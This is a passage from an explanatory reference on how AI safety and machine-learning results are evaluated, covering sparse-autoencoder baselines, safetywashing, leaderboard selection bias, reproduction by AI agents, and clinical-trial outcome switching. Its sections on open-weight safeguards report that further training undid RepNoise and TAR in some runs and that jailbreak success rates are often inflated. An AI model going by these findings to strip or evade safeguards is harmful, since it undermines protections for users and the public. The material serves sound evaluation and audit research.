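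The one clear advantage of SAEs was on the CoLA sentences whose labels disagreed with a majority vote of three language models, where the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Kantamneni and Engels had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they had been "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked for strong baselines.

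### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features and used a language model to generate 144 training examples for each. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

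The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Difference in means is a simple steering vector (see "Averages across models and test items").

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
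| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Wu and colleagues conclude in the abstract that SAEs "are not competitive" for steering or detection. The evidence is strong for steering, but the conclusion about detection depends on which SAE row a reader uses. Difference in means learns from the 144 examples, while the standard SAE method relies on a feature's published description. When the SAE method also used those examples to choose a feature, its gap to difference in means shrank from 0.247 to 0.025. Wu and colleagues included this fairer comparison and say in the results that the SAE method was not far behind the leaders.

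Even then, the SAE did only as well as counting words, which doesn't use the model's activations. A paper that compared the improved SAE only with the standard one could have reported a large advance without revealing that a much older technique worked just as well.

The abstract also calls ReFT-r1 "competitive on both tasks". ReFT-r1's average steering score was 61% of prompting's, with 80% on the smaller model and 48% on the larger one (this reference's arithmetic). Wu and colleagues disclose in the text that ReFT-r1 was significantly behind prompting on the larger model.

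### What defenders of SAEs say

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor feature descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' weak performance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by matching features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches among features that seemed likely to affect the model's output. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained worse than prompting.

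This is good evidence that SAEs can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but weaker evidence that they match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original study instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Their title says SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but their abstract claims only performance "close to on par" with LoRA.

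*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In the negative results, researchers choose a concept in advance and use an SAE to detect it or steer towards it. But a researcher might instead ask which features of a headline predict clicks, or what a model represents while it does addition. Training a probe for a named concept can't answer these open questions, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidates.

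The distinction is reasonable, but discoveries made with SAEs should be compared against baselines too. The mislabelled sentences and the tell-tale full stops were both such discoveries, and researchers could have made them with logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues do accept that an SAE can separate several independent features where an ordinary classifier finds only one, and that tools for labelling SAE features already exist.

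Another 2026 study questions whether the usual scores show that SAEs have found anything meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them, and compared these with normal SAEs:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
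| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The middle column shows that training the random parts accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.90 interpretability score, which would look impressive without that comparison. One of the partly random designs still let each feature's direction move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, so it could learn a fair amount. The study therefore shows that these measures are poor at distinguishing good features from bad ones, not that SAEs learn nothing.

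Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and their team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research.

### The missing control for general capability

A safety comparison can also lack an equally capable baseline. If a developer makes a model larger and applies a new safety method at the same time, a higher safety score may come entirely from the extra size. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They define "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

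They began with a table, *B*, of models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, called the first principal component (PC₁). Each model's capability score is its position along that component:

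capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the scores of 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. They treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

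Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Among tests of alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Both rankings also correlated with training compute, so a developer could expect to rank higher by spending more on training, without doing any safety research.

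A safety index built from such benchmarks can rise even when other safety measures get worse. In the invented example below, a developer replaces a small model with a large one and adds a new safety method. The last column shows scores for the missing control, the large model without the method. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Small model | Large model with safety method | Large model without it |
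|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Knowledge of moral rules | 65 | 75 | 76 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 70 | 65 | 66 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Safety index (mean) | 62.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 |

The developer could report that the safety index rose by three points, even though the model became worse at resisting jailbreaks and sycophancy, and the control shows that the safety method slightly lowered the index. The larger model's better answers raised the index enough to hide both problems.

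A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If larger models give fewer dangerous answers, their users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters when an author credits a particular safety method with the gain. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, because they found this hard to predict.

Their correlations are also uncertain. If the Chatbot Arena figure covers all 26 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 80%, so the true value could fall below their 40% threshold. This reference calculated the interval by treating the models as a random sample.

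### A trade-off that disappeared

In July 2026, *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues applied similar checks to four benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test an agent's resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The audit covered up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, though only five completed AgentDojo.

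Across 18 models, accuracy at recognising harmless records on R-Judge had almost no correlation with safety on AgentHarm (+0.02). Among the first seven, the more accurate models tended to be less safe (−0.64), which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Wang, Han and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 and found a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction a quarter of the time.

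A confidence interval would have shown how uncertain the correlation was. For a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, the interval runs from about −0.9 to +0.2. Even with 18 models, it runs from about −0.4 to +0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible (both intervals were calculated for this reference). Leaving out one developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

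The link to capability depended on how the researchers scored R-Judge. They compared three scores from the same answers with accuracy on MMLU:

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| F1, the benchmark's headline score | +0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy, the average for safe and unsafe records | +0.71 |
| Specificity, the share of safe records recognised as safe | +0.16 |

An author could therefore describe R-Judge as mostly a test of capability or as almost unrelated to it. The last figure was also unstable, falling from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

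F1 has another weakness that a simple baseline exposes. If a share *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

F1 = 2*π*/(1 + *π*)

On R-Judge, where 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

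The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking too. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, fewer than any other model. AgentHarm's score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

Wang, Han and colleagues also checked whether the safety scores predicted success on ordinary customer-service tasks after adjusting for knowledge. They found no association, but with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62. The strongest adjusted correlation was +0.72, between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is some evidence that AgentHarm measures what it should, but we can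 infer little from it about other kinds of safety.

### Thirteen methods and 288 rankings

The examples so far changed one or two choices at a time. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured what happens when researchers can vary several. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients, which some of the same researchers had carried out on 18 datasets. They considered four choices:

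| Choice | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 9 | All 18, or only those with many patients |
| Performance measure | 2 | Accuracy of predicted risks, or only the order of patients by risk |
| Treatment of failed runs | 4 | Replace with the average of the other runs, or with a random guess |
| Summary across datasets | 4 | Mean, median, average rank or number of wins |

These options give 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and another four reached second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about individual patients, got as high as third. Ten methods came last, joint last or second to last in at least one ranking. Nießl and colleagues conclude that "any method can achieve almost any rank".

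No honest researcher would try all 288 combinations, so they also simulated someone who makes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option most favours a chosen method. This brought eight methods to their best possible rank and three more to within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 methods needed at most two changes from the original analysis.

The choice of performance measure and datasets affected the rankings most, while the treatment of failed runs usually made little difference. These results are somewhat uncertain because eight of the nine dataset options discard about half of the data, and smaller samples produce noisier rankings. The methods weren't interchangeable, since a simple reference method called Clinical Only came first or second in about half of the rankings. Readers could learn this only by seeing many analyses.

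Researchers can limit this freedom by fixing their choices before they see the results (see "What medicine and finance require of those who report results"). They can also publish the range of rankings that other reasonable choices would have produced.

### Hidden variants behind a leaderboard score

Readers of Nießl and colleagues' study can see all 13 methods, but a developer may test many versions of a model in private and submit only the best to a public leaderboard. Before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete for users' votes. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how this kind of selection affects the evidence for a published lead in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*

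As with Chen and colleagues' 150 methods, the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. For 27 equally good variants with independent errors, the average excess is about two standard errors. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however, which reduces the inflation. If every pair of variants has a correlation of *ρ*, then:

average inflation ≈ 2 × √(1 − *ρ*) standard errors

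Yang and Chen estimated this correlation in one family of fine-tuned Qwen models. They got 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated the exam's subjects as the sample. By this reference's arithmetic, the formula gives an inflation of about 1.5 standard errors for the first estimate and 0.6 for the second.

Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there are or how correlated they are. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many variants a developer could have tried before the published lead would stop being convincing, and plot the answer for different correlations. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of 394 claims that a model is better than the one ranked just below it, 391 were not statistically significant even assuming no hidden selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard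 errors.

Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to be close, and the top models may still be far better than the bottom ones, so the leaderboard as a whole isn't meaningless. Hidden selection matters for the few leads that seem significant. The third-placed model's lead would no longer seem significant if its developer had tried as few as three variants. Yang and Chen have no evidence about how many variants the developers on this leaderboard tried.

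The same bias can arise within a safety paper when the authors try many versions of their own method but run the baseline once. It can also create a false regression. If the old model was the luckiest of 27 variants on a test, an equally good successor will probably score lower on it.

Statistical corrections can't reliably recover what authors leave out. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) applied an economists' method for correcting selective samples to public tables in which each paper reports results on only some datasets. In eight of 13 attempts, the estimated link between unobserved quality and the decision to report hit its mathematical limit, a sign that the data could not determine it. Howe argues that a reliable correction would need a factor that affects which results authors publish but not how good those results are, such as a conference's page limit.

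## How often headline claims survive reanalysis

Nobody appears to have measured how often the headline claims of AI safety papers hold up under reanalysis. *EvalSafetyGap* surveys 373 studies of evaluation and safety but doesn't pool their results, because their tests and scoring methods differ too much. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI and that researchers have little incentive to challenge published results. For the most advanced models, outsiders often can't check the claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with key sections of the risk report redacted.

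Reanalyses of smaller groups of papers, some about safety and some from neighbouring fields, use three kinds of test. Suppose a paper reports that a defence cut the attack success rate from 40% to 10%. Researchers could recompute that result from the paper's tables, rerun the experiment to see whether the rate is 10% again, or change the conditions, for example by tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method. The claim could easily pass the first two tests and fail the third. A pass rate pooled across all three would therefore depend mostly on which test researchers used.

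### Flaws in 50 computer security papers

van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Crimes*, examined 50 papers on defences that protect software while it runs. These defences usually slow the software down, so authors report the slowdown, or overhead, as well as the protection. The sample includes every eligible paper from four leading security conferences in 2010 and 2015, so nobody picked a paper because it looked suspicious.

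Two people independently checked each paper for 22 flaws. They disagreed about eight papers, and only two of the discussions added a flaw that one of them had missed. They found an average of five flaws per paper, or 4.6 excluding cases where a paper was too vague to judge. Only one paper had no flaws. The table shows seven of the flaws and includes the vague cases. Its two-year totals were calculated for this reference.

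| Flaw | Papers it could apply to | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| No indication of random variation or significance | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Unjustified use of only part of a benchmark suite | 42 | 29 (69%) |
| Wrong kind of mean | 29 | 14 (48%) |
| No cost measured except running time | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| Possible slowdowns not tested | 50 | 17 (34%) |
| No proper baseline | 50 | 17 (34%) |
| Results of individual programs not listed | 38 | 7 (18%) |

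Several benchmarking flaws can hide a regression. One is running only part of a benchmark suite, since its programs strain different parts of a computer. If a defence slows down memory operations and the evaluation leaves out the program that uses memory most heavily, the reported average overhead will be too low. Van der Kouwe and colleagues thought such underestimates very likely, given which programs authors tended to omit.

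A flawed paper can still have a correct headline claim, and the survey measured the effect of only one flaw, the use of the wrong kind of mean. Van der Kouwe and colleagues accept only the geometric mean for overhead ratios, a rule that others dispute (see "Averaging percentage changes across different measures"). They could recompute the mean for eight papers from the published tables or graphs. In four, the reported arithmetic mean differed from the geometric mean by less than 1%. In three, it was 2% to 16% higher, and in one it was more than twice as high.

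All these errors made the authors' own systems look slower than they were. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never lower than the geometric mean, so when lower numbers are better, using it in place of the geometric mean can only make the authors' results look worse. With a sample of eight papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with an error as large as the worst one runs from below 1% to about 53% (calculated for this reference).

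Other flaws, including unsuitable benchmarks, incorrect baselines and unfair tests of competitors, tended to make the new system look better than it should have. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating, and they admit to similar flaws in some of their own papers. Many of the flaws are easy to fix, and the team estimates that a few simple rules would have reduced the average number of flaws per paper from 4.6 to 1.7 and raised the number of flawless papers from one to nine.

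### Results that nobody can recompute

If a paper doesn't list its individual results, readers can't recompute the average. If the authors tested only one set of conditions, readers also can't tell whether the result holds under others. In *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization*, Thomas (2026) audited 40 papers on a version of Bayesian optimisation, a method for deciding which experiment to run next when each one is expensive. This version reuses knowledge from earlier tasks, and 98% of the papers never varied the budget, meaning the number of trials relative to the number of options.

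The better method can depend on the number of trials allowed (the budget). On a benchmark of drug responses, Thomas compared a method that always tries the most promising option with one that explores more. With 50 trials, the first method found the best option 5.0 percentage points more often. With 100 trials, the exploratory method found it 3.5 points more often. An average over both budgets could fall anywhere between these results, depending on the share of tests run at each, and the methods would tie if 59% of the tests used the larger budget (this reference's arithmetic). A paper that used only one budget couldn't show the reversal. Similarly, if a safety paper tests a defence against only one level of attacker effort, readers can't work out how well it does at another.

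Thomas's abstract reports that a new method beat an ideal choice between two existing methods by 18%. It omits a result given in the body of the paper, that the new method did 12% worse than an ideal choice among four.

When one paper's tables aren't enough, researchers can compare them with tables in other papers. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or social connections. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in a paper that was already available. If that method is a baseline, the low score makes the new method's lead look bigger.

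This doesn't mean two-thirds of the headline claims are wrong. The papers contain about 31 results each, so if every result had an independent 3.5% chance of being too low, about 67% of papers would have at least one (this reference's arithmetic). Ritzert compared each result with the best one published so far, which may have been a lucky run, and warns that some results may come from different test set-ups. The problem was less common on a group of datasets with a public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up how well a baseline should do.

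### Rerunning two safeguards

When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can train the model further and remove its safeguards. Some researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive this training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested two of these, RepNoise and TAR, using the developers' released models and code. They repeated each test five times with different random seeds.

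All the published results fell within the range of the reruns, but in two of the three RepNoise settings and all three TAR settings, at least one of the five runs largely undid the safeguard. Both papers therefore pass if the criterion is whether the published number is repeatable, but not if it is whether the safeguard reliably holds.

The second criterion is more relevant to security, because someone who wants to remove a safeguard can keep trying. Suppose a safeguard fails in a fifth of attempts. A researcher who tests it once has an 80% chance of seeing it work. But somebody who makes ten independent attempts will probably get past it:

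chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

An average over tests is misleading because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR's developers reported a mean over 28 tests, 20 of which used the same dataset and the same basic approach with different settings. A safeguard that worked perfectly in 27 of those tests and failed completely in the other would have a mean success rate of 96%. TAR's developers did report that one type of test largely broke the safeguard but, as Qi and colleagues note, didn't emphasise this in their security claims.

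Qi and colleagues also found regressions that rerunning the original paper's tests would not have revealed. The model with TAR did worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks, and it answered some harmful questions that the original model would have refused. A revised version of TAR fixed a weakness in the first but made the model too cautious about harmless biology questions.

### Reproduction by AI agents

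Rerunning a paper's experiments is slow for people, so researchers have begun to give the job to AI agents. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance, usually from the least resource-intensive experiment that would support the main claim, and decided how closely an agent had to match it. The agents could use any materials the original team had released.

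| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts (18%) succeeded. For human reproduction, Salunkhe and colleagues cite Raff, who in 2019 reported reproducing 162 of 255 machine learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

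The agents' low success rate reflects their own limitations more than problems with the papers. In 63 of the 400 attempts, an agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time, so most agents gave up early. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) similarly reports that its agent failed to replicate several results, though the researchers were confident those results were sound.

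The choice of denominator can also greatly change a comparison. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), agents drew up plans to reproduce numbers from prominent papers at ICML, another major AI conference, and from papers written by AI. For the ICML papers, 132 of 167 plans ran and 19 matched the published number. For the AI-written papers, 18 of 86 plans ran and 13 matched. Among plans that ran, the match rate was 72% for the AI-written papers and 14% for the ICML papers. Among all plans, the rates were 15% and 11% (both calculated for this reference).

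Agents did better when they only had to analyse existing data. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, built SEER-Repro, a benchmark of 20 medical papers that use data from an American cancer registry. They split each paper into findings and each finding into claims, such as the mean age of a group of patients. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's figure was within 5% of the published one.

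| Unit | Fully reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,694 of 2,190 (77%) |
| Findings | 579 of 901 (64%) |
| Papers | 0 of 20 |

Liu and colleagues report the first rate, and the other two follow from their counts. Someone could therefore describe the same work as a 77% success or a complete failure. The strictest reading is also the least fair, since it counts one paper as a failure even though the agent reproduced 187 of its 188 claims. Most failures did not come from mistakes in the papers. Of the 420 claims that the agent did not reproduce, 251 failed because of problems with the data, mostly records that were no longer available, and another 48 failed because of agent errors.

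In a second experiment, the agent changed one analytical choice at a time, such as which patients to include. It flagged 55 of the 579 reproduced findings because a reasonable alternative seemed to change an important conclusion. Experts reviewed ten of these flags and rejected nine, and the tenth needed further review. If those ten were typical, only five or six findings would still be in doubt, whereas an automated audit that treated every flag as a failure would have reported 55.

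### A fairer test of fairness methods

Some of the clearest reversals come from changing the conditions of a comparison. A model that decides who gets a loan may wrongly reject applicants from one racial group more often than those from another. In 2016, researchers proposed a simple remedy called postprocessing, in which a developer trains an accurate model as usual, then sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group so that the error rates match. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on this with more complicated methods.

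Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found two problems with the earlier comparisons. One was that researchers usually made postprocessing equalise the groups exactly, while its rivals could leave a gap. The size of the gap is:

gap = largest difference between any two groups in P(accepted | true outcome)

Here the true outcome is, for example, whether the applicant would repay the loan. A method can usually be more accurate if it is allowed a gap. In a hypothetical case, postprocessing might have an accuracy of 82% with no gap, and a rival might have 83% with a gap of five points. The rival looks better, but postprocessing might reach 84% if it were allowed the same gap.

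The methods also started from different models, so a fairness method built on a stronger model may win even if the method itself adds nothing. Cruz and Hardt solved this by "unprocessing" each fair model, which meant resetting its thresholds to maximise accuracy while ignoring fairness. This showed how good the underlying model was. They could then apply postprocessing to that model and compare the result with the fair model at the same gap.

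"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Each of the five main datasets was used to test 20 combinations of a model type and a fairness method (or none), with 50 settings for each. The study then took the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, which removes a model's fairness constraint, and applied postprocessing to it with various limits on the gap in error rates between groups. The postprocessed model matched or beat all the others. This is strong evidence against the usual assumption that postprocessing must be inferior because it is simple.

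Hardt helped invent postprocessing, which is a possible source of bias, though Cruz helped develop FairGBM, one of the methods that failed to beat it. A bigger limitation is that Cruz and Hardt tested only five fairness methods, because few of the others had usable code, and used only tabular data, not text or images. Their results give reason to doubt hundreds of claims but don't show what share of them is false.

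### Re-evaluating attacks and defences

Headline claims about jailbreaks also depend on who or what judges the answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) compared automatic scoring methods with human judgement and found that the existing ones significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. One reason is that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. The model may agree to a harmful request but give a useless answer, which a crude scoring method counts as a success.

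Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedBench*, also found from 37 jailbreak studies that existing evaluations lacked specific criteria for each question, which led to misleading conclusions about effectiveness. When they wrote guidelines for each question, the variance between evaluators fell by at least 76%. The drop looks smaller when measured in standard deviation, which fell by about half (this reference's arithmetic).

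Inflated success rates make attacks look more effective than they are, and they can also hide a regression in a model that appears safer. Suppose an old model complies with 60 of 100 harmful requests but gives only 15 useful answers. Its more capable successor complies with 40 and gives 25 useful answers. A paper that counts compliance would report a 20-point drop in the attack success rate, even though the number of useful harmful answers rose by ten.

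Claims about defences have also often weakened under harder tests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences for models with public weights and tested six of them on four models, in 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end of the test than at release. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an observation that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers report several hundred for the best defences.

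The result of 72 out of 72 does not establish a failure rate of 100%, because there were only six defences and runs with the same defence are likely to have similar results. "More harmful than at release" is also a strict standard, because a defence can fail it and still leave the model safer than it would be with no defence. One defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. In some other runs, the model became more harmful but also lost general ability, which is how several of these defences are meant to work.

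### Which papers get reanalysed

Researchers have good reasons to choose doubtful or influential papers, but the failure rate among those papers can be much higher than in the field as a whole. Suppose that 20% of headline claims are wrong, and that researchers are four times as likely to reanalyse a wrong claim as a correct one. Then half of the reanalysed claims will fail:

(0.2 × 4)/(0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%

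If a reanalysis that confirms a claim is also half as likely to be published, readers will see a failure rate of 67%.

Clear papers are also easier to refute. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR partly because the developers of both had defined the threats they covered and stated when their safeguards would fail. The developers had also released their models and code. A vaguer paper with no code would not have been tested, and an audit that left out such papers would reward researchers for making their work hard to check.

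The larger studies have their own biases. Salunkhe and colleagues sampled 1,000 papers, then favoured cheaper experiments and drew about a third of their benchmark from each of three groups. Papers without code are one of those groups, so they make up about a third of the benchmark, but they were only 13% of the papers that the researchers could classify in the original sample. Weighted by how common each group was in that sample, the best agents' success rates imply that an agent could reproduce about 30% of papers (this reference's arithmetic). Liu and colleagues chose recent or highly cited papers, which may be more reliable than average.

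### Designing an audit of safety papers

An audit could avoid most of these problems by drawing a random sample from all the empirical safety papers at a few conferences in a given year. System cards would need a separate sample, since outsiders usually can't rerun a company's internal tests. Before anyone looks for problems, two readers would record each headline claim, including the measure, the baseline and the size of the gain. They would settle disagreements without knowing whether the claim survived reanalysis.

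Each claim would then go through the three tests separately. The auditors would have to define survival in advance, perhaps like this:

| Test | What the auditors do | When the claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Recalculate the headline number from the paper's tables | It matches after rounding |
| Rerun | Repeat the experiment with at least five random seeds | The average gain is significant and at least half the published size |
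| Changed conditions | Tune the baseline equally, then try a second benchmark and a second judge | The new method is still better each time |

Other thresholds would be reasonable, as long as nobody adjusts them after seeing the results. A claim that a safeguard is secure needs a stricter rule for reruns, based on the worst run instead of the average. When the conditions change, the share of analyses that support a claim may be more informative than a pass or fail. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to reanalyse 324 papers in many ways. When the agents could reproduce a claim, an average of only 41% of the alternative analyses supported it, compared with 14% for the other claims. The paper suggests that being open about this share may be more useful than expecting every result to survive every check.

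The auditors should also look for regressions directly. For each paper with a full table, they could record whether the new method does significantly worse than the baseline on any measure and whether the abstract mentions it. This requires no computing and would give the first estimate of how common hidden regressions are. They would put papers that report only an average in a separate category.

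An audit's headline should give the survival rate both among the papers it could test and among all the papers it sampled. Suppose the auditors sample 100 papers, find enough information to recompute the headline claim in 40, and confirm 34. The survival rate is 85% among the testable papers, but among all 100 it could be anywhere from 34% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 60 claims would hold up.

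A sample of 100 papers would give a rough answer. If 60% of claims survived a test that the auditors could apply to every paper, the 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 70%. Halving that width would take 400 papers. Reruns are affordable if the auditors copy RECLAIM's limit of 96 hours per paper on a high-end chip, which Salunkhe and colleagues price at $2 an hour. One run of each of 100 papers would cost at most $19,200, and five runs at most $96,000, plus the cost of the agents and the people who check their work (this reference's arithmetic).

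If AI agents do the reruns, the auditors need to know how often the agents are wrong. They could mix in some papers that people have already reproduced, and some in which the auditors have secretly changed the published numbers. Let *s* be the share of sound results that the agents confirm, *f* the share of false ones they confirm, and *c* the share they confirm in the main sample. The estimated share of sound results is:

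(*c* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

If the agents confirm half of the sound results, 2% of the false ones and 30% of the whole sample, the estimated share of sound results is (0.30 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02), or 58%, about twice the raw rate. This correction assumes that the test papers are about as hard to reproduce as the rest, so people should still check a random selection of the agents' verdicts, including some of the successes.

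Finally, the auditors would have to decide whether to name the papers. Van der Kouwe and colleagues kept their verdicts anonymous because they saw the flaws as a field-wide problem, and they acknowledge that this makes their survey harder to verify. For an audit of individual claims, it would be better to publish every verdict with its evidence so that readers could check it. It would also be better to let the authors reply first, since they may know about a missing setting or broken download link that explains a failed rerun.

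## What medicine and finance require of those who report results

Medicine has audits of the kind that AI safety lacks. For more than twenty years, researchers have compared the published reports of clinical trials with their protocols, the plans that investigators wrote beforehand. A protocol names a primary outcome, the measure on which the investigators will judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Investigators use the primary outcome to work out how many patients they need, and they list their other comparisons as secondary outcomes. Choosing outcomes in advance, called prespecification, stops investigators from measuring twenty things and announcing whichever turned out best.

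Protocols are often private, so investigators also have to register a trial in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which dates each entry and keeps the old versions. In 2005, an international committee of medical editors announced that its journals would not consider unregistered trials. Anyone can now look up what a trial was supposed to measure. If patients did worse on an outcome that the published paper leaves out, the registry entry may be the only public record that investigators planned to measure it.

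### Outcomes that changed between the plan and the paper

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials with the journal articles that followed. The protocols came from the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, which had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. For 82 of the trials, the protocol or an article named a primary outcome. In 51 of those 82 (62%), the investigators had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, and none of their articles disclosed it.

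In 16 of the 51 trials, the changes favoured statistically significant primary outcomes. They favoured non-significant ones in 14, were mixed in 11, and had no clear direction in 10. Chan and colleagues point out that investigators may have dropped some significant results because those results favoured the control group. Those would be hidden regressions, but we can't tell from the data how many there were.

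The evidence of bias is stronger for how fully the articles reported each outcome. Chan and colleagues counted an outcome as fully reported if another researcher could include it in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for others when the outcome measured benefit, and 4.7 times as high when it measured harm, though the second estimate has a wide confidence interval of 1.8 to 12.0. If 50% of nonsignificant results were fully reported, these ratios would mean full reporting of 71% of significant benefit results and 82% of significant harm results (this reference's arithmetic). So the harm data most likely to be missing were inconclusive results. That is less alarming than investigators hiding clear harms, but evidence of a rare side effect is usually inconclusive in any single trial and becomes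 clear only when researchers pool several trials.

Of the 49 investigators who answered a questionnaire, 42 said they had reported all their outcomes, but the documents showed that none of the 42 had.

### Fifty-eight letters to five journals

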